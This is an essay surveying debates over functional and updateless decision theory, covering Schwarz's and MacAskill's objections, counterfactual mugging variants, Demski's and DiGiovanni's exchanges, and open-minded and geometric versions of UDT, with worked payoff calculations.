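Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published the objections he had raised when he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. (Soares later set out the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* with a co-author, in Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*.)

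Schwarz makes the stakes in the blackmail case more lopsided. The victim can make a single payment of $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and the victim will never face anything like this again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

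Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on whom one compares. Suppose a hundred payers and a hundred refusers play Nesov's game, and half of each group see tails. The payers win $10,000 fifty times and lose $100 fifty times, so they average $4,950, while the refusers average nothing. But among the people Omega asks for money, every refuser finishes $100 ahead of every payer. Schwarz thinks the second kind of comparison is the better test of a theory, because one should look at how agents fare across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. He says the first kind would matter to an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime, though even she would have to know what situations the agent would face.

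He also does not accept that "fair" picks out a neutral set of problems. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a related difficulty. If someone punishes whoever acts as a copy of the FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and others may not.

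In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 10, a miserable life at 1 and never existing at 0. Let p be the probability that his father followed FDT, and suppose his father would still have had him if he did not follow FDT. The son gets 1 if FDT recommends having children and an expected 10 × (1 − p) if it recommends against. An FDT agent therefore has children if p exceeds 0.9, and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has none and gets 10.

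A defender could answer that the CDT agent is free-riding, since he exists only because his father didn't reason as he does. That is a good reason for the family as a whole to favour FDT, but it is much less clear why it should persuade a selfish man who already exists. He is in the same position as an agent that has already heard "tails".

Schwarz accepts that people who resist blackmail and cooperate with one another often prosper, but he would attribute this to their desires. Someone who would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about others. This weakens the practical argument for FDT, but it doesn't apply to Omega's bet, where the agent is stipulated to care only about money.

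### The bomb in the left box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case with much higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

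FDT recommends Left. Let D be the sum of money whose loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs D / 10^24 on average, because you meet the bomb only if the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100, so Left is the better policy unless D exceeds $10^26. Judged in advance, this isn't strange, since people run much greater risks of death every day to save far less than $100, but here you make the choice when you can already see the bomb.

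MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain which state of the world you are in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings the most. CDT and EDT both satisfy it in Bomb by recommending Right. Taking Left violates it, and so does paying Omega, since an agent that knows the coin landed tails is certain to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. The principle amounts to consequentialism, in the economists' sense, for agents that have no uncertainty left. Anyone who pays Omega for UDT's reasons has already rejected it, so it can't refute them without further support, though Bomb shows how much they have given up.

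A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that the case depends on what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulation saw nothing in Left, it would have taken Left, so an agent that does see a bomb there knows the predictor made a mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb did not affect the prediction, so even UDT tells it to take Right. The theories conflict only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

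MacAskill also doubts that FDT has clear implications. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent will presumably treat her success as a mere correlation and take both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Ignoring such a correlation looks more defensible in Omega's bet. If Omega expects every Scot to pay, a Scot who would refuse still gets $10,000 on heads, so refusing is worth $5,000 before the toss and paying is worth $4,950.

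MacAskill's example of two calculators is harder to answer. One comes from a foreign country and shows a minus sign exactly when the other shows none. The two calculate different functions if people there read the sign as we do, but the same function if they read it the opposite way. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor is running your decision function depends on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols, and that FDT therefore often gives no definite advice.

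### Does it matter how the agent got there?

Abram Demski replied to MacAskill on behalf of UDT, which he considers a more concrete statement of the same idea. He claims that UDT gets the most utility, meaning the highest expected value according to the agent's own prior. MacAskill had found this standard unattractive. If your prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus, he argued, you shouldn't order avocado just because your prior recommended it. Demski answered that the best policy according to the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like. Suppose you gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, and you value your favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Always ordering avocado is then worth 0.7 in expectation, while ordering your favourite is worth 1. The policy and the updated judgement agree here because what you would order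 if you liked avocado has no effect on what you get if you like hummus.

Discussing Bomb, Demski proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and that agents should be judged by how they fare under that whole procedure. Under the procedure behind Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never face a bomb. Schwarz prefers to compare agents who are already in a situation, regardless of how they got there. Much of the dispute about FDT is over this difference. In Omega's bet, Demski's rule would include everyone who enters the game, while Schwarz's test would include only the people who lost the toss.

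Defenders of FDT often suspect that critics misread the set-up. A LessWrong post from August 2025, for example, is titled *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. In the discussion of Schwarz's review, one commenter argued that if predictors never err, a CDT agent does better than an FDT agent only in situations that can't arise, such as one where a CDT agent finds a million dollars in a transparent box. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors that sometimes err, which makes such situations rare but possible.

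Someone else passed on a reply from LessWrong, which said Schwarz should not simply assume that "you" are the real person receiving the demand. You might be only hypothetical, in the predictor's reasoning or in a case that never happens, and whether you pay determines whether you are real. Schwarz answered that he was certain he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He could see what the writer probably meant, but he saw no argument that it should affect a rational choice. His reply seems fair, at least if the predictor's models have no experiences, as writers usually assume about Omega.

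### A good disposition and a rational act

Arguments for paying Omega often conflate the claim that it is good to be disposed to pay with the claim that paying is rational once the coin has landed tails. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic has little reason to deny the first claim, since the disposition has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

MacAskill would keep the first claim and drop the second. He suggests applying one standard, such as CDT, to everything we assess, including acts, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may then be to betray one's partner, while the right character to have is a cooperative one, perhaps because others can recognize cooperative people. He sees no contradiction in saying that cooperating is irrational but comes from a disposition that it is rational to have.

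MacAskill understands CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. On that reading, if FDT agents get richer, that is a reason to follow their procedure, not to change how we judge acts. Similarly, a chess player does well to avoid bringing the queen out early, even though the rules define winning by checkmate.

Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that it would be strange to hope that a beloved daughter follows FDT and yet deny that FDT is correct. MacAskill answers that his hope would depend on what he knows. If he knew what was in the opaque boxes and his daughter didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. Likewise, before Omega tosses the coin, a mother should hope that her daughter is someone who would pay, but if she has already seen it land tails, she should hope that her daughter will refuse. So the argument about the daughter repeats the original disagreement, with the mother's knowledge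 in place of the agent's.

MacAskill's proposal doesn't help an agent that lacks a disposition to pay when Omega arrives. *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out any explicit commitment before the toss, and once the agent has heard "tails", acquiring the disposition just costs it $100. A critic of FDT will think this is the correct result. A defender needs an argument for paying that still applies after the agent has heard "tails", and that doesn't assume the agent should care about a toss it knows it didn't win.

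### Losing whichever way the coin falls

Chris Leong, a contributor to LessWrong, thought there was such an argument. He and another contributor, Cousin_It, independently came up with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In it, Omega is a perfect predictor and asks the agent for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result.

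An agent that updates on hearing "heads" reasons that the $10,000 depends on what it would have done after tails, which paying now can't affect, so it refuses. It refuses after tails for the same reason, and gets nothing either way. An agent that pays after both results gets $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 either way. An agent that pays only after heads loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, for an average of $4,950.

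In Nesov's puzzle, someone who refuses to pay after losing the toss still has his $100. Here that is no consolation, because someone who pays would be $9,900 richer after the same result. Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* restates the problem with a button that helps the person who presses it and harms the same person in the case where the coin fell the other way. Suppose pressing it brings $100 and costs the other self $10,000. People who don't care about the other case will press it after either result, so they lose $9,900 whatever happens. Leong expects some readers to doubt that a perfect predictor could exist, but he thinks a theory that fails when predictors are perfect probably has deeper problems.

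It is less certain that the example shows an agent needs to stop updating. One of Leong's readers pointed out that an agent may expect to act the same way after heads as after tails. Paying after heads is then strong evidence that Omega predicted it would pay after tails, and so that it will receive $10,000. An EDT agent can therefore pay because it expects to receive the money in the actual world, without giving any weight to tails. One suggested fix is to have Omega ask for $200 after tails, so that paying in one case no longer guarantees paying in the other. But with $10,000 at stake, an agent that would pay $100 would very probably pay $200, so most of the evidence remains.

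Even if the example refutes updating, it doesn't follow that one should pay in counterfactual mugging. One can condemn the refuser in this example with the modest principle of dominance, that you shouldn't follow a policy if another would leave you better off however the coin lands. That principle doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, because a payer who loses the toss is $100 worse off than a refuser. One participant in these discussions called it "an unprincipled fudge" to care about the other result only in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. But dominance is an old and respectable principle, so relying on it isn't an ad hoc exception.

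A side bet brings the two problems closer. Suppose people can bet on the coin at even odds before it falls. A payer who stakes $5,050 on tails finishes with $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 if the coin lands tails and $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 if it lands heads. A refuser who makes no bet finishes with nothing. If he does bet, the payer can add the same bet to hers and still finish $4,950 ahead of him either way. This answers anyone who refuses because they dislike risk. But the payer must place her bet before the toss, when Nesov's agent has never heard of the game. And after she has won $5,050 on tails, she can still ask why she should give Omega $100.

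### A secret worth keeping

The card game between Alice and Bob in *Embedded Agency*, in which she loses p² dollars when he gives her card a probability p of being high, comes from Garrabrant, in *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game*. The original also gives Bob a reason to be honest. He loses p² dollars himself if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so if his real probability is q, his expected loss is

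q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is smallest when p equals q. They play only once.

If Alice always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability r, a hidden card is high with probability 1 / (2 − r), and her average loss is 0.5 / (2 − r) dollars. Her loss rises with r, from 25 cents if she never shows a low card to 50 cents if she always does.

The card game answers one complaint about counterfactual mugging, that nobody should trust a stranger who tosses a coin in private and then asks for money. Bob is only trying to guess well, and Alice's losses come from her need to be able to keep a secret. But the game lacks the feature that made the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma persuasive.

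| Problem | Policy chosen in advance | Policy of an agent that updates |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | +$9,900 on heads, +$9,900 on tails | $0 on heads, $0 on tails |
| Counterfactual mugging | +$10,000 on heads, −$100 on tails | $0 on heads, $0 on tails |
| Card game | −$0.25 with a high card, −$0.25 with a low card | −$1 with a high card, $0 with a low card |

With a low card, Alice is in the same position as Nesov's agent after tails. The game makes the structure of counterfactual mugging more believable, but it gives her no new reason to hide the card.

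### Leong and Demski on the bet already lost

Leong had earlier asked LessWrong's readers why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging, and argued the point at length with Demski. He thought the case differed from Newcomb's problem, where an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box turns out, in effect, to have done so. An agent that refuses to pay Omega likewise turns out not to have committed to paying, but after losing the toss it would prefer not to have committed.

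Demski argued that the purpose of decision theory is to guide later choices, and that people think about these problems in advance, when the coin could still land either way. Judged at that point, decision methods that lead an agent to pay do better. A CDT or EDT agent that asked which method would serve its future self best, by its present estimates, would therefore choose an updateless one. If it later refused to pay, it would abandon a conclusion it had reached knowing that the coin might land tails.

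Leong accepted this for future bets. He was asking about someone who has made no such resolution and faces Omega after the coin has landed. He objected that it is circular to tell that person that paying does better on average, because the average includes a result that didn't happen, and whether such results should count is the question in dispute. Demski thought the argument for ignoring that result was the circular one, since anyone who dismisses it because it didn't happen is already reasoning as an updating agent does.

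They also disagreed about how much a single case can show. Demski held that an agent has to learn how to reason, so refusing a few times need not be irrational as long as it eventually stops. In a truly isolated case, he said, any behaviour might be reasonable. Leong replied that he was asking about someone who meets Omega only once, and that Demski's answer sounded very much like permission to refuse. He then raised the stakes: Omega asks you to lose a hand because it would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski compared this to losing a hand to save someone who would have done the same for you. He considered this a good exchange because your own life could just as easily have been at risk.

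By the end, both recommended updateless choice for the future but differed over how to justify it. Leong preferred to rely on the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma because it needs fewer philosophical assumptions. Demski admitted that much of his argument fails for agents with limited reasoning ability, and that refusing to pay seems sensible if the bet is on the first digit of pi. Leong seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether to pay after losing the toss. Demski gives a strong reason to become someone who pays, but a person who hasn't done so and has just lost can accept that reason and still keep his money.

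### Commitment without the claim to rationality

On 8 July 2026, a contributor to LessWrong proposed that the forum had been wrong to call this subject decision theory. The contributor suggested the name "commitment theory" for the study of how an agent should bind its future self to act irrationally, leaving decision theory to cover which choices are rational. The contributor asks readers to make a "great commitment" now, which is to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made it will refuse blackmailers, pay the driver who rescued him from the desert, and otherwise follow FDT. He can do this while admitting that the acts are irrational, and without believing that he changes the past or that other possible worlds are real.

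The contributor tests the idea on a version of Bomb in which taking the right-hand box requires hours of cleaning instead of a $100 payment. The character in the story sees the bomb, weeps, works out what an earlier self would have chosen, and reaches for the right-hand box. But he can't betray that earlier self, so he takes the bomb. The story makes his choice understandable as a kind of loyalty. The contributor leaves open whether anybody could keep the commitment when it means taking the bomb, and thinks the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

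This position fits well with what MacAskill and Schwarz allow, and it drops the claim they objected to most. But it accepts that a rational act can differ from what an ideally committed agent would do, which Yudkowsky and Soares denied. Unless the great commitment leaves the agent no choice, the position also faces the same difficulty as resolute choice, since the agent can ask why an earlier resolution should count against $100 now. The character's feeling that breaking faith would be unbearable answers that question, but only by giving him something to care about besides staying alive, and Schwarz would explain his behaviour the same way.

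Nesov's agent, however, has made no commitment. It could make one on hearing the offer, but it would then have to decide whether to judge "what it would have been good to commit to" by its original even odds or by what it knows now.

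## 2020–2026: from which state of knowledge should the policy be chosen?

An agent that pays Omega judges its policy from a state of knowledge other than its current one. With a fair coin, it is easy to overlook how many earlier states it could use, because the agent gives heads and tails even odds until it hears the result. In July 2009, the LessWrong contributor MBlume asked about a bet where the odds do change, in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*. An urn holds one marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, provided the agent would have paid had it been blue. The agent has studied the marble for years, and its credence in red has risen and fallen. Without its knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows it a chart of the prices.

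If r is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth

r × 1,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = 1,000 × (2r − 1)

Paying is worth +200 if r is 0.6 and −400 if r is 0.3. An agent that has held both credences can therefore conclude that it should pay or that it shouldn't, depending on which year's credence it uses.

One reader thought the agent should use all the information it has. Another replied that an agent who pays can't be doing this, because "all" would include Omega's report that the marble is blue. The second reader also mentioned hindsight bias in the law, a similar problem. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care should ask how likely the accident looked beforehand, even though it knows the accident happened. But a court usually knows roughly which earlier moment to consider, whereas MBlume's agent has years of them to choose from.

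### What Omega holds fixed

When Omega finds a red marble, it has to work out what the agent would have done about a blue one. The answer partly depends on whether Omega supposes that the agent's evidence would have been different too, which MBlume didn't specify.

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.6 in red and runs a test that reads "blue" for 70% of blue marbles and 20% of red ones. It will get a "blue" reading 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 40% of the time, and its credence in red will then fall to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. After a "red" reading, its credence will rise to 0.8. The table gives the value of each policy before the test.

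| Policy | Omega keeps the actual reading | Omega considers the readings a blue marble would have given |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +200 | +200 |
| Pay only after a "red" reading | +360 | +60 |
| Pay only after a "blue" reading | −160 | +140 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

If Omega keeps the actual reading, what the agent would do after one reading doesn't affect its payoff after the other. An updateless agent that still uses its original 0.6 will therefore refuse after a "blue" reading, just as it would if it had updated on the test. If Omega instead considers the readings a blue marble would have given, the best policy at the outset is to pay regardless of what the test shows, even though a "blue" reading lowers the agent's credence to 0.3. The earlier and later credences lead to different choices only in this second version, so the rest of the section uses it.

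### May the agent use the fact that it has met Omega?

The same problem arises without a marble when the agent might meet No-mega, the rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. The agent should commit to paying Omega only if p, the probability of meeting No-mega instead, is below about 0.33.

In November 2020, a LessWrong contributor set p at 0.5 and concluded that UDT doesn't tell the agent to pay after all. The natural objection is that an agent facing Omega knows it hasn't met No-mega, but the contributor answered that it also knows the coin landed tails. If the agent may use one of these facts, it needs a reason not to use the other.

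| What the agent treats as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the predictor nor the coin | +$2,475 | +$5,000 |
| That the predictor is Omega | +$4,950 | $0 |
| That the predictor is Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

The usual verdict in favour of paying comes from the middle row. One participant in the debate defended this row as a way of stating a problem that people can solve, but admitted that nothing in UDT singles it out, since the theory aims to set aside everything the agent has learned. The same participant objected that rival predictors could be used to support any verdict, since one could just as well imagine a predictor that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma.

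Another participant tried to keep p low without updating. Some priors give less weight to hypotheses that take longer to describe, halving the weight for each additional bit. A description of No-mega has to include both Omega's game and No-mega's interest in it, so it is longer than a description of Omega alone. If it were two bits longer, No-mega would be a quarter as likely as Omega, p would be 0.2, and paying would be worth $3,960, compared with $2,000 for refusing. The participant thought the real difference might be a hundred bits or more. A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* also favors paying because "muggers" are more likely than "anti-muggers" under a broad prior.

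This answer is better than ruling out rival predictors, but it relies on No-mega's prize staying at $10,000. With twenty extra bits, No-mega has only about a millionth of Omega's weight, but if it offered $10 billion, it would still add about $9,500 to the value of refusing. An agent that values money without limit can't dismiss such possibilities just because they are complicated.

### The earliest prior, and the same coin every week

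The most thorough form of updateless choice uses the agent's earliest prior for every decision. It is appealing because no earlier self would have wanted to bind the agent to do anything else. In the marble case, an agent that chooses this way pays at 0.6, however much evidence for blue it has seen since.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes a case in which an updateless agent keeps losing money. After a coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week, forever, based on that single toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails. By the original odds, paying is worth $4,950 a week on average, so an updateless agent never stops, and after ten years it has paid about $52,000. Demski expects many readers who would gladly pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth.

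His other example is Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy agrees with what an updating agent would do. Suppose the agent's prior gave it an even chance of living there or on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent should refuse Omega on Earth, even after a lifetime there with no sign of such lizards. The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes a prior that excludes worlds like Lizard World. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and a broad prior will include many such worlds.

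Demski considers a rule he calls "eventual learning". The agent acts on its prior, updated on everything it had learned up to some earlier date, and that date moves forward without limit. With a lag of a year, the agent pays Omega for about 52 weeks and then stops. At even odds this policy is worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, because Omega foresees when the agent will stop and, after heads, would have paid only for those weeks. With the marble, the agent would take into account a test from ten years ago but not one from last month. The length of the lag can therefore decide whether the agent pays, and it is hard to see what would make one lag correct. Demski uses the rule to show that an agent following UDT as it stands can refuse to learn, and doesn't propose it as a requirement of rationality.

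### The prior held when one adopts the policy

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) defines updatelessness as choosing what you would have wanted to commit to "before you learned everything you know now". Stastny notes that the meaning depends on how you define that earlier position. He separates several reasons for choosing this way and warns that they lead to different theories.

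One of them is a commitment made now for the future. Someone who makes it has a good reason to disregard some of what she learns later, but not what she already knows. If she adopts the policy while her credence in red is 0.6, she should pay. If the test has already lowered her credence to 0.3 when she considers the policy, always paying is worth −400, so she should not commit to it.

The drawback is that the verdict depends on when she happened to start thinking about decision theory. Wei Dai pressed this point in 2024, in a long exchange with Anthony DiGiovanni in the comments on the latter's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni held that an agent should become updateless with respect to the prior it has at that moment. Wei Dai imagined delaying the decision until he had settled the philosophical questions, but resolving to use today's prior when he made it. He might then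 reason that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution if he had known about updatelessness. His failure to do so was only a historical accident, which he could correct by using his fifteen-year-old self's prior. Another commenter questioned why a person's present self should get to lock itself in forever, since few people would want their ten-year-old selves to have had that power.

DiGiovanni replied to Wei Dai that he had made no mistake from his present point of view. A hypothetical earlier self might have preferred another plan, he said, but he isn't that person. This answer is consistent, and it means he doesn't have to follow the plan he would have chosen as a child. It also implies that a commitment binds an agent only if the agent actually made it, so Nesov's agent, which never had the chance to commit, should keep its $100. Anyone who thinks it should pay accepts that an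 agent can be bound by a commitment it only would have made, and needs some other reason not to follow the plan they would have chosen at fifteen or ten.

Wei Dai also found it strange that updating should be correct if nearly everyone stops doing it. Agents that expect to gain by becoming updateless will do so, and most later agents will descend from them. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because those agents' predecessors bound them to be updateless and he has no such predecessors.

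### A prior revised when new possibilities come to mind

Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) is about agents that discover a relevant possibility they had never thought of. Never having thought of a possibility differs from giving it a low probability, because conditioning can only redistribute probability among hypotheses the agent already has. They call an agent "closed-minded" if it keeps its old plan after the discovery. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

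Suppose the agent with the marble has always thought that it came from a bag in which 60% were red, then realizes that it might have come from a factory that makes only blue ones. If the agent decides it should have given the factory a probability q from the beginning, its revised prior for red is 0.6 × (1 − q), which is below one half when q exceeds one sixth. At q = 0.1, red has a probability of 0.54 and paying is worth +80. At q = 0.4, the probability is 0.36 and paying is worth −280. Ordinary test results still don't change the prior, so the agent can correct an oversight without giving up its reason to pay after losing.

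The difficulty is that somebody else may choose what the agent thinks of. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Alice faces a predictor that moves first but foresees her response. If she would drive straight on whatever it does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when it drives on, it drives on and she gets −1. In a crash she gets −10. Against a normal predictor, she therefore commits to driving straight on.

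Then the predictor drives on, and Alice realizes for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve. If she thinks she should have given them a probability c, driving on is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if c exceeds 0.1. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it will drive on to make her consider that it may be crazy.

A closed-minded Alice can't be exploited in this way, but she will crash into a predictor that really is crazy. Macé and colleagues define one kind of open-minded agent that always follows its revised prior and another that keeps its old plan whenever revising would expose it to exploitation. No policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from exploitation. They prefer to follow the revised prior, which seems right if the agent trusts it, since denying an opponent a small advantage isn't worth a 10% chance of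 a crash. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that a revocable commitment is worth less. They answered that the agent isn't giving up *expected* value in the relevant sense. That is true by the revised prior, but by her original prior Alice should have stood firm.

There is also no agreed way to set the revised prior. Under one popular principle, an agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. In the marble case, that leaves q open, and whether the agent pays depends on q. Critics of the principle point out that a new idea can be evidence for one old hypothesis over another.

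A similar problem arises even without a predictor. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth can normally expect its predictions to converge on the correct ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide's *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that one well-known method for adding hypotheses along the way loses this guarantee, and offers a modified method that keeps a version of it.

Macé and colleagues also meant their proposal to let an agent revise its prior because it has changed its mind about how priors should be set, which one of them called "philosophy" in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Demski goes further and asks what prior a designer should give an artificial agent if people aren't sure which of two priors expresses their own considered beliefs. They would want the agent to learn which one does, and he thinks people are in the same position themselves. Under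 this broader view, MBlume's chart of market prices might also give the agent reason to think it should have trusted other people's estimates from the start. But the agent would have to separate this reason for revising its prior from the chart's evidence that the marble is blue, and nobody has given a general rule for doing so. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, accordingly defines the idea loosely, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

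### Letting hypotheses bargain

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) makes a more definite proposal. In its example, people who want either puppies or rainbows build a powerful machine, which considers each equally likely and will soon learn which they want. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. Before the machine learns the answer, the expected value of making whatever people turn out to want is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while that of always making rainbows is only 50. An updateless machine therefore behaves as if it had updated.

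Now suppose people who want puppies also care how many puppies the machine would have made if people had wanted rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people want rainbows, they now value the rainbows made in both cases, so always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making what people want is still worth 95. The updateless machine will therefore fill the world with rainbows, even after it has learned that everyone wants puppies.

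To prevent this, Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback:

Product over hypotheses H of [EU(π given H) − EU(updating policy given H)]

Under the puppy hypothesis, the fallback is worth 90 and a world of rainbows is worth nothing, so an agreement between the hypotheses never produces a world of rainbows. A reader objected that if both hypotheses give both cases equal weight, the machine may as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if people really wanted half of each, but that if the even odds express uncertainty about what they want, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster.

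It is unclear whether an agent that bargains in this way would pay Omega. Suppose "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses. Paying costs the tails hypothesis $100 and brings it nothing, so it will not agree. Demski had noticed this in 2024 and suggested only that paying might be part of a larger bargain. If "Omega tossed a fair coin" is instead a single hypothesis, the expected gain under it is $4,950, and the agent pays. A coin toss fits naturally into one hypothesis about a fair coin, but the colour of a marble that has been in an urn for years looks more like a separate hypothesis. The agent might therefore pay after losing the toss but refuse after losing the bet on the marble, even if both were equally uncertain beforehand.

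Demski admits another flaw. If a policy can beat the fallback under either of two hypotheses only by doing worse than it under the other, the product is zero for every policy that does no worse than the fallback under both. The formula then scores the fallback the same as a policy that would do better under all the other hypotheses.

### Updating after all

An agent could avoid the choice of prior by updating on everything. Once Omega reports a blue marble, the agent's credence in red, r, is 0, so it refuses to pay the 1,000 units. Omega foresees this and gives the agent nothing when the marble is red. While r is still 0.6, the agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 200 units to bind itself to paying if the marble is blue.

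DiGiovanni defends a policy of this kind against a charge of inconsistency. In one version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin, wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and ensure that she can't tell the awakenings apart. In DiGiovanni's example, she can first take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, for an expected value of $1.50. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

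Suppose she believes on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. If she follows EDT, she also assumes she will make the same choice at both awakenings. The later bet then seems worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she takes it. She ends up losing $2 whichever way the coin lands.

DiGiovanni answers that this depends on what Beauty can do on Sunday. If she can bind herself, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she has no reason once she wakes to choose as though it were still Sunday. For the same reason, he thinks an agent should commit to paying Omega if it has advance notice, but should refuse if it is "born into" the problem. A critic objected that Beauty counts the extra awakening twice, once in her probability and once in her winnings. DiGiovanni replied that her belief about the coin shouldn't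 depend on her decision theory.

DiGiovanni seems right about belief, but being certain that the marble is blue doesn't by itself commit an agent to refusing the bet. To get from certainty to refusal, he relies on the claim that the other result "simply doesn't exist". An updateless agent can agree and still take the bet, so the dispute remains where Leong and Demski left it.

### Doubts among UDT's supporters

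In September 2023 Wei Dai wrote, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he was no longer sure "whether UDT is even on the right track". He thought it had uncovered a series of problems rather than solved one. One of these problems concerns selfishness. Someone about to be copied may want both resulting people to prosper, but afterwards each may care mainly about himself. UDT avoids this conflict only because its utility function ranks possible histories of the whole world and cannot single out one person as "me".

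A researcher who had worked with Demski on the theory likewise concluded that nobody yet knows a fully satisfactory way to build an updateless agent, and doubted that having one would greatly improve how agents bargain. Defenders answer that learning something at least never harms an updateless agent, because it can still coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. That holds as long as the agent's prior already covers what it learns, and Alice's difficulty in Chicken begins when hers doesn't.

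In the 2024 essay, Demski imagines a critic who says that any agent that updates will have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would keep UDT either. In *Tiling Without Omniscience*, Demski and colleagues have since proved one for the 2009 version of UDT, showing that such an agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies itself to the best act that doesn't. This removes one of Demski's replies to the critic, but an agent with no reason to modify itself can still have Lizard World in its prior.

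Wei Dai has also considered an agent that cares about the result that didn't occur, but less than about the actual one. Let k be the weight the agent gives to gains under that other result, with 1 for a fully updateless agent and 0 for an updating one. With a fair coin, the agent should pay c dollars for a prize of G if k × G exceeds c. With Nesov's amounts, any k above 0.01 is enough. If the prize were only $101, k would have to exceed 0.99, and Wei Dai thought it reasonable for someone who cares somewhat less about the other result to refuse. For the marble, with r at 0.6, the agent should pay if k × 0.6 exceeds 0.4, which requires k to be above two thirds. With r at 0.3, it should refuse for any k from 0 to 1.
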